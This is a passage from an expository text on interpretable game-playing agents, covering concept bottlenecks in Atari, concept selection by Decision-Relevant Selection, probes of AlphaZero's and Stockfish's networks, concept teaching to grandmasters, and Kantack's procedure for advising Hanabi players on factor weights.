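Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network for the third step, because networks are easier to train than trees. They then fitted a tree, whose branches people can follow, to imitate the network. In Skiing, for instance, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

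### The Pong agent that watched the wrong paddle

The tree for Pong was more surprising. It compared the heights of the agent's and the opponent's paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

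To test this reading, the researchers hid the opponent's paddle but left it in play. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary neural-network agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible and doesn't reveal the problem.

Deleting the opponent from the list of objects fixed the problem. SCoBots trained on the shorter list could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and in the normal game they averaged 17.5 points, about the same as the 17.2 for those trained on the full list. The ordinary agents relied on the opponent too, so the named concepts did not cause this reliance, but they let people see it and remove it easily.

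Shortening a list by hand can also lower an agent's score. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the fighters' past positions and speeds, among other things, from the list for Boxing, the average score was 69.0, compared with 97.1 for the full list and 90.3 for an ordinary agent. They describe SCoBots as at least equal to ordinary agents in all nine games, but in Boxing this is true only of the version with the full list.

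A missing concept hurts a readable agent more than an opaque one. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects and kept only the objects' properties, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games, while the neural networks did significantly worse in only one. A tree that tests one number at a time must be given the distance between two objects, whereas a network can work it out from their positions.

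The experiments also gave SCoBots nearly perfect information about objects, read directly from the game's memory. When 5% of objects were missing and positions had small errors, the neural-network versions still learned roughly as well in every game except Kangaroo. A more serious limitation is that a list of objects doesn't describe a maze's layout, which an agent needs in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Concepts that change the decision

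SCoBots relied on people to decide which concepts to keep for each game. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates this step with a method called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), which selects a limited number of yes-or-no concepts from a bank. DRS is based on the principle that a concept matters if dropping it would merge situations that need different moves. For example, two situations in which an agent stands next to a door might differ only in the concept of whether it faces the door. Without that concept, the agent can't tell when to go forward and when to turn.

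Two definitions make this precise. The Q-distance between two states is the largest difference between their action values for the same move:

D(s, s′) = the maximum over all moves a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the set does not distinguish. If ε is zero, each move has the same value in all states that the concepts group together, so the agent loses nothing by treating those states alike.

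Raman and colleagues illustrate the idea with four states, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a ring. On each turn, the agent can stay where it is or move to either neighbour. A turn that starts in state 1 or 3 earns 1 point, and a turn that starts in state 2 or 4 earns nothing. The rewards they report fit a discount factor of 0.9, which gives these action values under the best policy:

| Current state | Stay | Move to a neighbour |
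|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 or 4 | 8.1 | 9 |

The agent should stay in an odd-numbered state and leave an even-numbered one. If it may use only one concept, it can use "the number is even", which merges state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4. The merged states have identical values, so the abstraction error is 0.

"The number is a multiple of 3" picks out state 3 and merges the other three. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 but 8.1 in state 2, while moving is worth 9.1 in state 1 and 9 in state 2. The abstraction error is the largest gap, 1.9. An agent with this concept has to do the same thing in states 1, 2 and 4. Its best policy is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3, so it leaves state 1 when it should stay. Its average reward over the four starting states is 9.1, compared with 9.5 for the agent that knows whether the number is even.

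### How the selection works

Training a policy on every possible set of concepts would take far too long. One of Raman and colleagues' test games has 44 candidate concepts, and there are more than seven billion ways to choose 11 of them. DRS instead trains one ordinary agent, records states from its play, and estimates the action values in those states. An optimisation program then searches for the set of concepts that gives the smallest total Q-distance between merged states, which are states where every selected concept has the same value.

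The program must also separate a minimum share of the pairs of states in which the agent's best moves differ. Raman and colleagues start this share at 75% and lower it by 5 percentage points at a time if no set of factors can reach it.

The number of states is manageable because most combinations of concepts never occur. Pong has 228 candidate concepts, but 200,000 steps of play produced only 1,951 different combinations. Selecting the concepts took less than ten minutes in every environment, while training a policy can take hours.

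Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version of DRS finds the lowest possible abstraction error. That version has no minimum share and must separate pairs in order, starting with the largest Q-distance. They dropped the ordering rule for their main experiments because it made the agent worse at CartPole, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested. For example, one set of concepts might merge a single pair of states with a Q-distance of 5, while another merges ten pairs with a Q-distance of 1 each. The tested version selects the first set because its total is 5 instead of 10, even though the second has the lower abstraction error.

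### What the guarantee is worth

The abstraction error also limits how much reward an agent can lose by relying on a set of concepts. If the concept predictor makes no mistakes, the best policy based on those concepts falls short of the best possible policy by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. At a typical value of 0.99, 1 − γ is 0.01, and the formula multiplies the error by 20,000. If a game gives between 0 and 1 point per move, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only when the abstraction error is below 0.005.

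In the four-state example, the guarantee is loose even at a discount factor of 0.9. For the "multiple of 3" concept, the formula allows a loss of up to 380, but the actual loss is at most 0.9, for an agent that starts in state 1. Raman and colleagues note that the squared term is standard in this area of theory and hard to improve on. The guarantee does establish that an abstraction error of zero causes no loss, but for realistic errors, the case for DRS depends on experiments.

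### How well DRS chose

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on CartPole, Pong, Boxing, a grid game called MiniGrid and a simulation of insulin dosing. In each one, DRS could keep a quarter of the candidate concepts. They compared it with random selection and two simple statistical rules. The "variance" rule favours concepts that are true about half the time, and the "greedy" rule favours concepts that leave the least variation in action values.

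When the agents received the true value of every concept, DRS did best in four of the five environments. It beat the next best method by 159% in CartPole, 44% in insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong.

In a second set of tests, which left out insulin dosing, neural networks predicted the concepts from the screen. They were at least 95% accurate, except on the velocity concepts in CartPole, where they were at least 85% accurate. Raman and colleagues added a variant called DRS-log that allows for these errors. If two states really differ in a concept, the predictions will also differ when both are right or both are wrong. At 95% accuracy, the probability of this is 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.91. At 85%, it falls to about 0.75, so DRS-log gives less credit to concepts that are hard to predict.

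DRS and DRS-log performed best or nearly best in all four of these games, including Pong. Raman and colleagues suggest that the concepts DRS chose for Pong work well under uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that the policy received the predictors' graded outputs instead of a plain yes or no, which may have given it extra information about the game.

The concepts DRS selected in MiniGrid make sense. The agent has to find a key and open a door, and DRS kept an average of three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces. The variance and greedy rules selected none of these.

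Even well-chosen concepts did not guarantee good play. CartPole agents with only two concepts scored at most 38 out of 100. With three concepts, they scored up to 77 when the predictors were 95% accurate, but no more than 43 at 85% accuracy.

Raman and colleagues also simulated a person who corrects half of the selected concepts, chosen at random, during play. They mostly used weaker predictors and policies, to leave room for improvement. The agents that used DRS again scored highest, leading by 87% in MiniGrid and 40% in CartPole, but by only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. In CartPole the corrections raised the DRS agent's reward by 7%, so most of its lead came from starting with better concepts.

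A last test compared DRS with human choices, using bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes. Earlier researchers had chosen 112 of these by hand. DRS chose the same 112, and with 80 it came within 0.6% of the accuracy of the full set. But the variance rule also chose the same 112, so this test doesn't show that decision relevance is a better basis for choosing factors than variance.

DRS can't add a concept that the bank lacks. Its candidates in the games were mostly thresholds on variables, such as whether a velocity is below −1, so people had already decided what to measure and often where to set the thresholds. DRS also can't recognise a misleading concept. The bank for Pong included the height of the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball so closely that its height separates nearly the same states as the ball's height does. The selection rule therefore provides little basis for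 choosing the ball's height over the paddle's. A person would still have to spot the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found.

### A merit score for the Hanabi factors

DRS looks for the concepts an agent needs to play well. Cyclone's human-like version imitates a person instead, so its factors should be the ones that person uses. For this, Kantack and colleagues propose a simpler score, λ. It assumes that a player gives every available move a value in each of g situations. The score is the average error that remains after choosing the weights that reproduce those values most closely:

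λ = the minimum over w of (1/g) × Σ |yₖ − Hₖᵀw|

Here yₖ lists the player's values for the moves in situation k, Hₖ lists the effect of each move on each factor, and w is the list of weights. To judge a factor, one calculates the error λ with and without it. If λ hardly changes, the list of factors doesn't need that one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in a single situation a player values playing a card at 4, giving a clue at 2 and discarding at 1. If the only factor is 1 for the play and 0 for the other moves, the best weight is 4. The fit is wrong by 2 for the clue and by 1 for the discard, so the error is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. Adding a second factor that is 1 only for the clue reduces the error to 1, so the second factor is worth keeping.

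Nobody can observe these values, because a player's choice shows only which move they prefer, not how much they prefer it or how they rank the rest. Kantack and colleagues report no values of λ for their twelve factors. A practical substitute would be to remove one factor at a time, refit the weights, and count how many of the 376 recorded decisions Cyclone still matches.

Either measure can be misleading when factors overlap. If two factors are nearly duplicates, removing one barely changes the error, because the other provides almost the same information. A researcher who tests each factor separately and then discards all those that seem unimportant could lose both. Recalculating the score after every removal avoids this.

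### Concepts that training discovers

Some researchers let the agent learn its own concepts during training, without specifying what they should mean. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents in StarCraft battles and a foraging game. Each agent condenses what it has seen into a fixed number of concepts and bases its action values on them. A separate network has to reconstruct the agent's observations from the concepts, which keeps the concepts connected to things the agent can see.

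The number of concepts has to suit the game. Sun and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 24. With 8, performance dropped sharply on one of the hardest StarCraft maps. Using 24 helped little on small maps and gave people more concepts to interpret.

Sun and colleagues name the concepts after they have been learned. They measure how strongly each concept affects the reconstruction of each type of observation, such as the state of a particular enemy. They then pair every type with a different concept so that the combined strength of the links is as high as possible. In one battle, Concept 9 became much more active just as the team began a counter-attack, and the pairing linked it to one enemy unit. Sun and colleagues state that this meaning applies to "this run", so training the team again could give Concept 9 a different meaning.

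The pairing method must also assign a concept to every type of observation, so a concept can receive a name even when the link is weak. The name reflects what the concept helps to reconstruct, which may not be what makes it important to a move. The name "Enemy 3" also doesn't describe a tactic that a player would recognise, such as concentrating fire on one target.

*Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes an earlier method for StarCraft teams, leaves even more to interpretation. It compares the activity of one randomly selected concept with the units' health, position and distance from the enemy. One unit contributes strongly early in the battle, and the paper suggests that this is probably because it was under attack. This is a plausible story about a single episode, like many that Atrey and colleagues found attached to saliency maps.

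A concept can be important to an agent's play and still explain nothing to a human player if it has no name. The Go agent's concepts in *Prism* (2026) are identified only by number. Disabling the concept the agent used most lowered its win rate by 9.4 percentage points, while disabling one it used less often lowered it by 48.2.

Comparing discovered concepts with known ones is a more systematic way to name them. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), which is not about games, does this by checking how well each discovered concept predicts each known one. Several discovered concepts can end up with the same name. The method also needs a list of human concepts, which discovery was supposed to make unnecessary, and it can't name an idea that people haven't had yet.

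### The dispute over hand-made factors

Raman and colleagues object to choosing concepts by hand because it takes expertise and time, gets harder as the number of candidates grows, and doesn't guarantee how well the agent will play. *GRAIL* adds that definitions don't carry over from one game to another. Even with more effort, people may be able to list only ideas they already have, while an agent that plays better than they do may rely on others. AlphaStar's commentators faced this problem.

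Delfosse and colleagues defend predefined concepts because concepts learned without supervision are not guaranteed to match human ones. Their Pong agent supports this view. They could repair it with one deletion because they recognised the opponent's paddle in the tree. If the tree had labelled the paddle "Concept 16", they would first have had to work out what the label meant, and might have mistaken it for the ball, since the ball and the paddle move together.

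Automatic selection and hand-made concepts are compatible. DRS chooses from a bank of concepts that people wrote, and its results suggest that a program can often narrow a long list better than simple rules can. For explanations meant for players, it makes sense for people to write a long list, a program to shorten it, and people to check what remains for shortcuts.

The list may still omit concepts that nobody thought of. If an agent limited to the listed concepts plays much worse than an ordinary one, the list may be incomplete, but the CartPole results show that inaccurate concept predictors can have the same effect. Giving the agent the true value of every listed concept separates the two causes. If it still plays badly after adequate training, the list is probably incomplete.

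## Finding named factors in an agent that was not built on them

Most strong agents have no built-in list of factors. Their neural networks turn the board directly into a score or a move, and nobody decided what the steps in between should mean. Researchers can still look for factors with a probe, a small model that estimates a named factor from the network's internal activity. They can also use a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent and that people can understand.

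### How a probe works

A neural network processes a position in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. To look for king safety in one layer, a researcher needs a formula that gives king safety a value in any position. The researcher calculates this value for thousands of positions, records the layer's activations for the same positions, and trains the probe to predict the value from the activations. The simplest probe is a weighted sum:

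predicted king safety = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ + b

where z₁ to zₙ are the activations, v₁ to vₙ are the probe's weights and b is a constant. These weights only help the probe read the factor. They don't show how much the factor counts in the choice of a move.

The researcher then tests the probe on new positions. A common score is r², which is 1 if every prediction is perfect and 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average.

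A high score doesn't prove that the network learned the concept of king safety, because the board contains everything needed to work it out, and a complicated probe could compute it on its own. Researchers therefore tend to keep the probe simple and train another one on the raw description of the board as a control. If only the probe on the activations succeeds, the network has made the factor easier to read than it was in the raw description.

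### What researchers found in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. For each position, its network estimates the result and gives every move a probability, and a tree search uses these outputs to choose a move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether the network had still learned concepts that people use.

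The researchers took some of their concepts from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves, such as forks and pins. For most concepts, they trained each probe on about 100,000 positions from human games. Each of the network's 20 layers had 16,384 activations, but the training method penalised large weights, so a probe could use only a small fraction of them. Besides the control on the raw board, they trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe couldn't fit just anything.

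Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the board. Probes in the middle of the network predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 from step 64,000 of one million training steps onward. Probes also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and were more accurate in later layers. This suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before the tree search begins. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read from any layer. A second training run gave very similar results.

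McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation leaves out such exchanges because its search handles them, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

AlphaZero is not public, so other researchers can't check these results directly. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* reports similar results from repeating the concept tests on large open-source chess networks of comparable strength.

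In AlphaZero, some concepts, including threats and the difference in material, become harder to read in the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found the same pattern in a different kind of network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". McGrath and colleagues suggest more ordinary explanations. The network may use a concept in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

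An experiment in Pálsson (2024), *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, shows that a linear probe can miss information that a network has encoded. Pálsson trained a network to compress chess positions and then rebuild them. As training went on, the rebuilt positions showed more reliably whether White had a queen, so the compressed version must have contained that information. A probe that was itself a small neural network detected the improvement, but a linear probe did not. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

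### A readable factor may not be a used one

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Kings are generally safer once the queens are off the board, so a probe for king safety might partly be detecting whether the queens are still there. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't distinguish a concept from something that regularly accompanies it. They also point out that probes measure only correlation, so a network could represent a concept without using it to choose moves.

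Pálsson compared how accurately a probe can detect a concept in Stockfish's network with how much the network's play depends on that concept. He trained versions of the network on data from which he had removed one concept, such as having an extra queen or the bishop pair. Each version then played against the normal one, and he measured the concept's importance by the rating points lost. Probe accuracy had a correlation with importance of 0.69 for a linear probe and 0.73 for a neural-network probe. Pálsson considers these correlations too weak to judge importance from accuracy alone.

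He got a better result by probing both versions of the network and measuring how much the probe's accuracy dropped when the concept was missing from training. With a neural-network probe, this drop correlated with importance at 0.92. But his plots show only six concepts, so all these correlations are rough, and the method requires retraining the agent for every concept.

A concept can also affect an agent's play before it becomes easier to read from the agent's network. Pálsson describes a study in which Lovering and colleagues tested an AlphaZero-style agent for the board game Hex on positions where it could find the right move only if it understood a certain concept. During training, the agent began to pass these tests with the help of its search before the concept became easier to read from its network. An explanation based only on the network would have missed the concept.

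None of these tests explains why the agent chose a particular move. To show that it chose a move for king safety, a researcher has to change king safety inside the network and measure how the preference for that move changes. Suppose a network values move a at 0.62 and move b at 0.55, and a probe reads a safer king after move a. The researcher could take the position after a, adjust the activations until the probe reads the same king safety as after b, and run the remaining layers. If the value of a falls to 0.56, king safety accounts for 0.06 of the 0.07 gap between the moves. If the value stays at 0.62, the network represents king safety but doesn't appear to use it for this choice, at least in the form the probe reads.

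In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) run a related test on AlphaZero by amplifying a concept inside the network and checking whether its moves change. McGrath and colleagues warn that such changes can push the activations into a state that never occurs in play, where the rest of the network may produce nonsense. Changing the board instead is also a problem because concepts are linked. If a queen is pinned in front of its king, moving it to safety exposes the king to check. Even without these problems, the test would explain only the network's preference, and the move AlphaZero plays also depends on its search.

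*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a way to connect concepts to moves without changing the network. For each layer of a chess network, it calculates the expected change in each Stockfish 8 concept from the moves that layer favours. For example, if a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 0.5 and 30% to one that lowers it by 0.2, the expected change is +0.29. This is a factor change like Cyclone's, averaged over several moves. It shows how the favoured moves would affect king safety, but the layer may favour them for some other reason.

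### Copying the agent with a readable model

A surrogate avoids the network's internal activity altogether. The researcher collects the agent's outputs for many positions and trains a simple model to reproduce them from named factors. McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero's estimate of the result, v, which lies between −1 and 1:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the values of the concepts in the position, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

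When the only concepts were the differences in the number of each type of piece, the weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn. With six broader concepts from Stockfish, the weights showed that material began to affect the network's evaluation at about training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility at about step 32,000.

Kramnik's observations support this order. He studied 100 games between each pair of successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw any of the measurements. In his view, the version from step 16,000 valued the pieces only crudely, while the one from step 32,000 valued them soundly. He thought the version from step 64,000 differed from that one mainly in king safety. The weights come from a model of the network's evaluation, but Kramnik saw the same development in actual play.

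Pálsson found that a surrogate built from named terms captured only about half of the variation in the scores of Stockfish's neural network. He used version 14.1, which still had both the network and an older evaluation with thirteen named terms. He fitted a weighted sum of those terms to the scores from each on 100,000 positions. The fit to the older evaluation was almost perfect (r² = 0.999), as expected, because that evaluation is itself such a sum. For the neural network, r² was only 0.497.

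King safety was one of the largest disagreements. Pálsson estimated how much each term added to the fit, averaged over different combinations of the other terms:

| Term | Neural network | Older evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (whether an advantage is enough to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
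| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

These contributions, summed over all thirteen terms, should equal the r² of the full model. They do for the older evaluation, but for the network they add up to 0.75 instead of 0.497. The network's contributions are therefore better for ranking the terms than as exact amounts.

King safety was also among the hardest concepts to read from the network with a probe. Pálsson suspects that this is because the network has a better way of evaluating king safety, not because it hardly considers the king. In two positions he examined, the older evaluation favoured the attacker because of king safety, while the network's evaluation slightly, and correctly, favoured the defender. The table shows that one formula for king safety matters little to the network, but the idea that players have in mind may matter much more.

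A surrogate that is fairly good at evaluating positions may still be poor at explaining moves. Suppose scores typically vary by 2 pawns from one position to another. A surrogate with an r² of 0.5 then has a typical error of about 1.4 pawns, while the two moves it has to compare may differ by only 0.4 pawns. The errors will partly cancel, because most pieces are in the same places after either move. But the overall r² doesn't show whether they cancel enough, so a researcher has to test the surrogate on pairs of moves.

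One way to remove this gap is to let the surrogate play, as Delfosse and colleagues did with their decision trees for Atari games. An explanation taken from such a tree exactly describes the agent that is playing, even if the tree no longer matches the network it came from.

### Rules and programs as surrogates

A logical rule can express an idea such as "move the knight to a square where it attacks two pieces at once", which a weighted sum can't easily do. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns such rules from examples of chess moves. Each rule combines conditions from a fixed vocabulary and suggests a move when all of them hold. A fork, for instance, is a move after which the moved piece attacks two squares that hold opposing pieces.

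The system looks for rules that match as many of the example moves and as few of the moves the player didn't make as possible. Krishnan and colleagues score a rule by its coverage, the share of positions in which it applies, and by its divergence, how far its suggestions differ in quality from the moves played, as judged by an engine.

The examples were 1,297 moves by beginners in online games, so the rules imitate people rather than an agent. By Stockfish's evaluation, the rules came closer to the beginners' play than random moves did, but random play is an easy baseline to beat. The same procedure could use an engine's moves as examples. Krishnan and colleagues did not try this, and a few short conditions may not capture a strong engine's reasons for its moves.

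The same paper presents a method that writes whole programs, with loops and conditions such as "if the way ahead is clear". The programs control a character in a simple grid world, and the method learns them from the rewards they earn instead of from another agent's moves. On five of six tasks, its programs earned at least as much as an earlier method's, and it tried at most 63 different programs per task, compared with 295 to 30,278 for the earlier method. Krishnan and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the rules or the programs.

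### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes and surrogates can find only concepts that people have already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players might not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

When AlphaZero searches a position, it produces a best line of play and many inferior ones. Schut and colleagues look for a list of weights that gives the network's activations a higher score at each step of the best line than at the same step of the inferior lines. Among the lists that do this, they choose the one that uses the fewest activations. The result is an unnamed concept that is stronger when AlphaZero follows the best line. The method can also find concepts that stay weak along that line, such as a danger AlphaZero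 avoids.

This produces many candidate concepts, most of them useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tests whether another program can learn the concept. As the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept. They trained it on a small set of examples and tested it on new ones. To pass, a concept's examples had to help the student more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. They also required that the student initially agree with the final AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of moves, which removed 97.6% of the candidates.

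The second filter tests for novelty by keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games can reconstruct it better than patterns from human games can. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

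| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

It's not clear that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may only have prepared them to look for strange moves, but argue that players at this level already do. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have tested this. The experiment with the student program had such a control, but the one with the grandmasters didn't. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

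The puzzles show how hard these concepts are to put into words. In one, a grandmaster chose the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

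In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare an unusual pawn advance in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, but say this description may not fully capture it. They also found that the concept is connected to the known concepts of space and recapturing pieces. A player can learn from examples like these, but the concept still has no name to use in a factor explanation.

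### Using a network's concepts to guide commentary

In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, the 2024 study of chess commentary introduced earlier, Kim and colleagues use probes to read familiar concepts from a Leela network.

Stockfish 8 scored 200,000 positions for each concept. A linear probe was then trained to tell the highest-scoring 5% from the lowest-scoring 5%, using the activations in a late layer. For each move, the system compares the probes' outputs before and after and selects the concepts that change most. The language model GPT-4o then writes the comment, using these concepts and the engine's evaluation.

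The probes were 91% accurate on average. They were almost perfect for space and rooks, and 96% accurate for the safety of White's king, but only 74% accurate for White's queens. These figures probably overstate how well the probes work on ordinary moves, because it is much easier to tell a very safe king from a very exposed one than to notice that a single move has made the king slightly safer.

The ranking also omits how much weight the agent gives each factor. A move may change mobility a great deal and king safety only a little, and the agent may still have chosen it for king safety. The comment isn't contrastive either, because it compares the position after the move with the position before it, not with the position another move would have produced.

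Five players rated above 1500 on Chess.com judged comments on 50 moves. The average correctness score, from 0 to 1, was 0.36 for GPT-4o alone, 0.43 when it also had the engine's evaluation, and 0.60 when it had both the evaluation and the concepts. Comments people wrote on an online forum scored 0.62. An older program scored 0.63, but its comments averaged only nine words, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

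The players also recorded what was wrong with the comments:

| Type of error | GPT-4o alone | With evaluation | With evaluation and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves or pieces that aren't there | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Misunderstood tactics or immediate advantages | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Misunderstood long-term advantages | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Wrong evaluation of the move or position | 32% | 30% | 34% |

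The concepts reduced the simpler errors, although some of that improvement may come from a list of all attacks on the opponent's pieces, which the system also gave the language model. The concepts did not reduce errors about long-term advantages, where named factors such as space and pawn structure should help most.

Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so a newer one would probably make fewer of these errors. An advantage of Kim and colleagues' approach over QUEEN, the 2026 system described earlier, is that a reader can inspect the concept scores behind a comment and see whether a mistake began with the probe or the language model.

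## Telling a player how to change the weight they give each factor

Even an accurate comment on one move leaves the player to work out what to do differently in the next game. In 2021, Kantack and colleagues proposed that an agent should instead estimate the weights behind a player's choices and recommend changes to them, such as "value safe discards more". They call this AI instruction and developed it with Cyclone, whose strategy is a list of twelve weights.

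### How well players know their own weights

The idea came from the poor first guesses at Cyclone's weights. According to Johns Hopkins APL, Kantack supplied those guesses himself and called the need to adjust them "a shocking result". Kantack and colleagues conclude that players cannot accurately state the weights they use. If so, telling a player to value a safe discard at 0.8 is of little use, because the player doesn't know whether they now value it at 0.1 or at 2. A player can follow advice to value it more without knowing their current weight.

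One player's record is weak evidence about players in general. Part of the gap between his stated and fitted weights may also come from Cyclone, because the fitted weights have to compensate for its unrealistic model of the partner.

Psychologists have tested the same question on far more people and found more accurate self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had 723 people make 100 choices each between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, and afterwards the participants reported how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Many participants had apparently used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages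 without them were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44.

Parents choosing schools were less good at stating the weights behind their choices. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, using the weights parents stated instead of the weights fitted to their choices would have changed 464 of 2,828 choices, or about 16%.

Choices in Hanabi are probably harder to introspect about than choices between homes, because a home's size is shown on the screen, while a Hanabi player has to estimate how likely a card is to be playable. Morris and colleagues also told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose. Even then, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, so AI instruction may suit some players much better than others.

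### From recorded choices to advice

The procedure has six steps:

1. Record the player's move in a set of positions, along with the effect of every available move on each factor.
2. Calculate the agent's value for each of those moves.
3. Wherever the agent prefers a different move, find the smallest change to its move values that would put the player's move on top.
4. Find the single change in weights, δw, that comes closest to producing all those changes in value.
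5. Set the least important entries of δw to zero, one at a time, while the altered agent still matches enough of the player's choices.
6. Give the player the reverse, −δw.

The reversal is needed because δw makes the agent play more like the player, and the advice should do the opposite.

For the fourth step, let yₖ be the agent's move values in position k, zₖ the altered values that favour the player's move, and Hₖ the table of each move's effects on the factors. The procedure picks the δw that minimises

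Σ |Hₖᵀδw − (zₖ − yₖ)|²

This is a least-squares fit. The 376 decisions, with 20 possible moves in each, give 7,520 equations in only twelve unknowns, so the fit can rarely satisfy them all.

Take the simplified Hanabi agent with two factors, which gives a weight of 1 to playing a playable card and 0.1 to discarding a safe one. As an invented example, suppose a player has made two decisions, each about a card that is certainly safe to discard:

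| Chance the card is playable | Agent's value for playing | Agent's value for discarding | Player's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 | Discard |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | Play |

The agent's choice for the 90% card already matches the player's, so that position requires no change in the discard weight. To make the agent discard the 50% card, the value of discarding has to rise from 0.1 to just above 0.5, say to 0.52, which requires an increase of 0.42. Least squares gives an increase of 0.21, the average of the two. The player would be told to make the opposite change, "value safe discards less".

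With a discard weight of 0.31, the agent still plays the 50% card. Kantack and colleagues acknowledge that δw may not bring the two into agreement. Repeating the procedure from the new weights helps. In this example, each round halves the remaining distance to 0.52. After five rounds, the discard weight is about 0.507 and the agent matches both choices.

### Mistakes in the published procedure

Anyone who programs AI instruction from the paper will need to correct a few things, including the formula for the third step. The formula does not find the smallest change because it leaves the chosen move's own value out of an average that should include it. If the agent values two moves at 1 and 0 and the player picks the one worth 0, the formula raises that move's value to just above 1. Moving both values to about 0.5 would be a smaller change overall (a distance of 0.71 instead of 1).

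The paper's step-by-step listing presumably contains a misprint. It subtracts the move values in the opposite order from the equation in the text, but still reverses the result. A program that followed the listing literally would tell the player in the example to value discards more, although they already value them more than the agent does.

The loop that deletes entries also has a fault. It runs while agreement is above the threshold, so it stops only after a deletion has brought agreement to or below the threshold. Restoring the last deleted entry would fix this. The threshold must also be higher than the agent's agreement with the player before any changes. Otherwise the loop deletes every entry, leaving no advice to give, and never stops.

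### Why many sets of weights fit the same choices

Kantack and colleagues correctly observe that more than one δw can account for a player's choices, but the reason they give is wrong.

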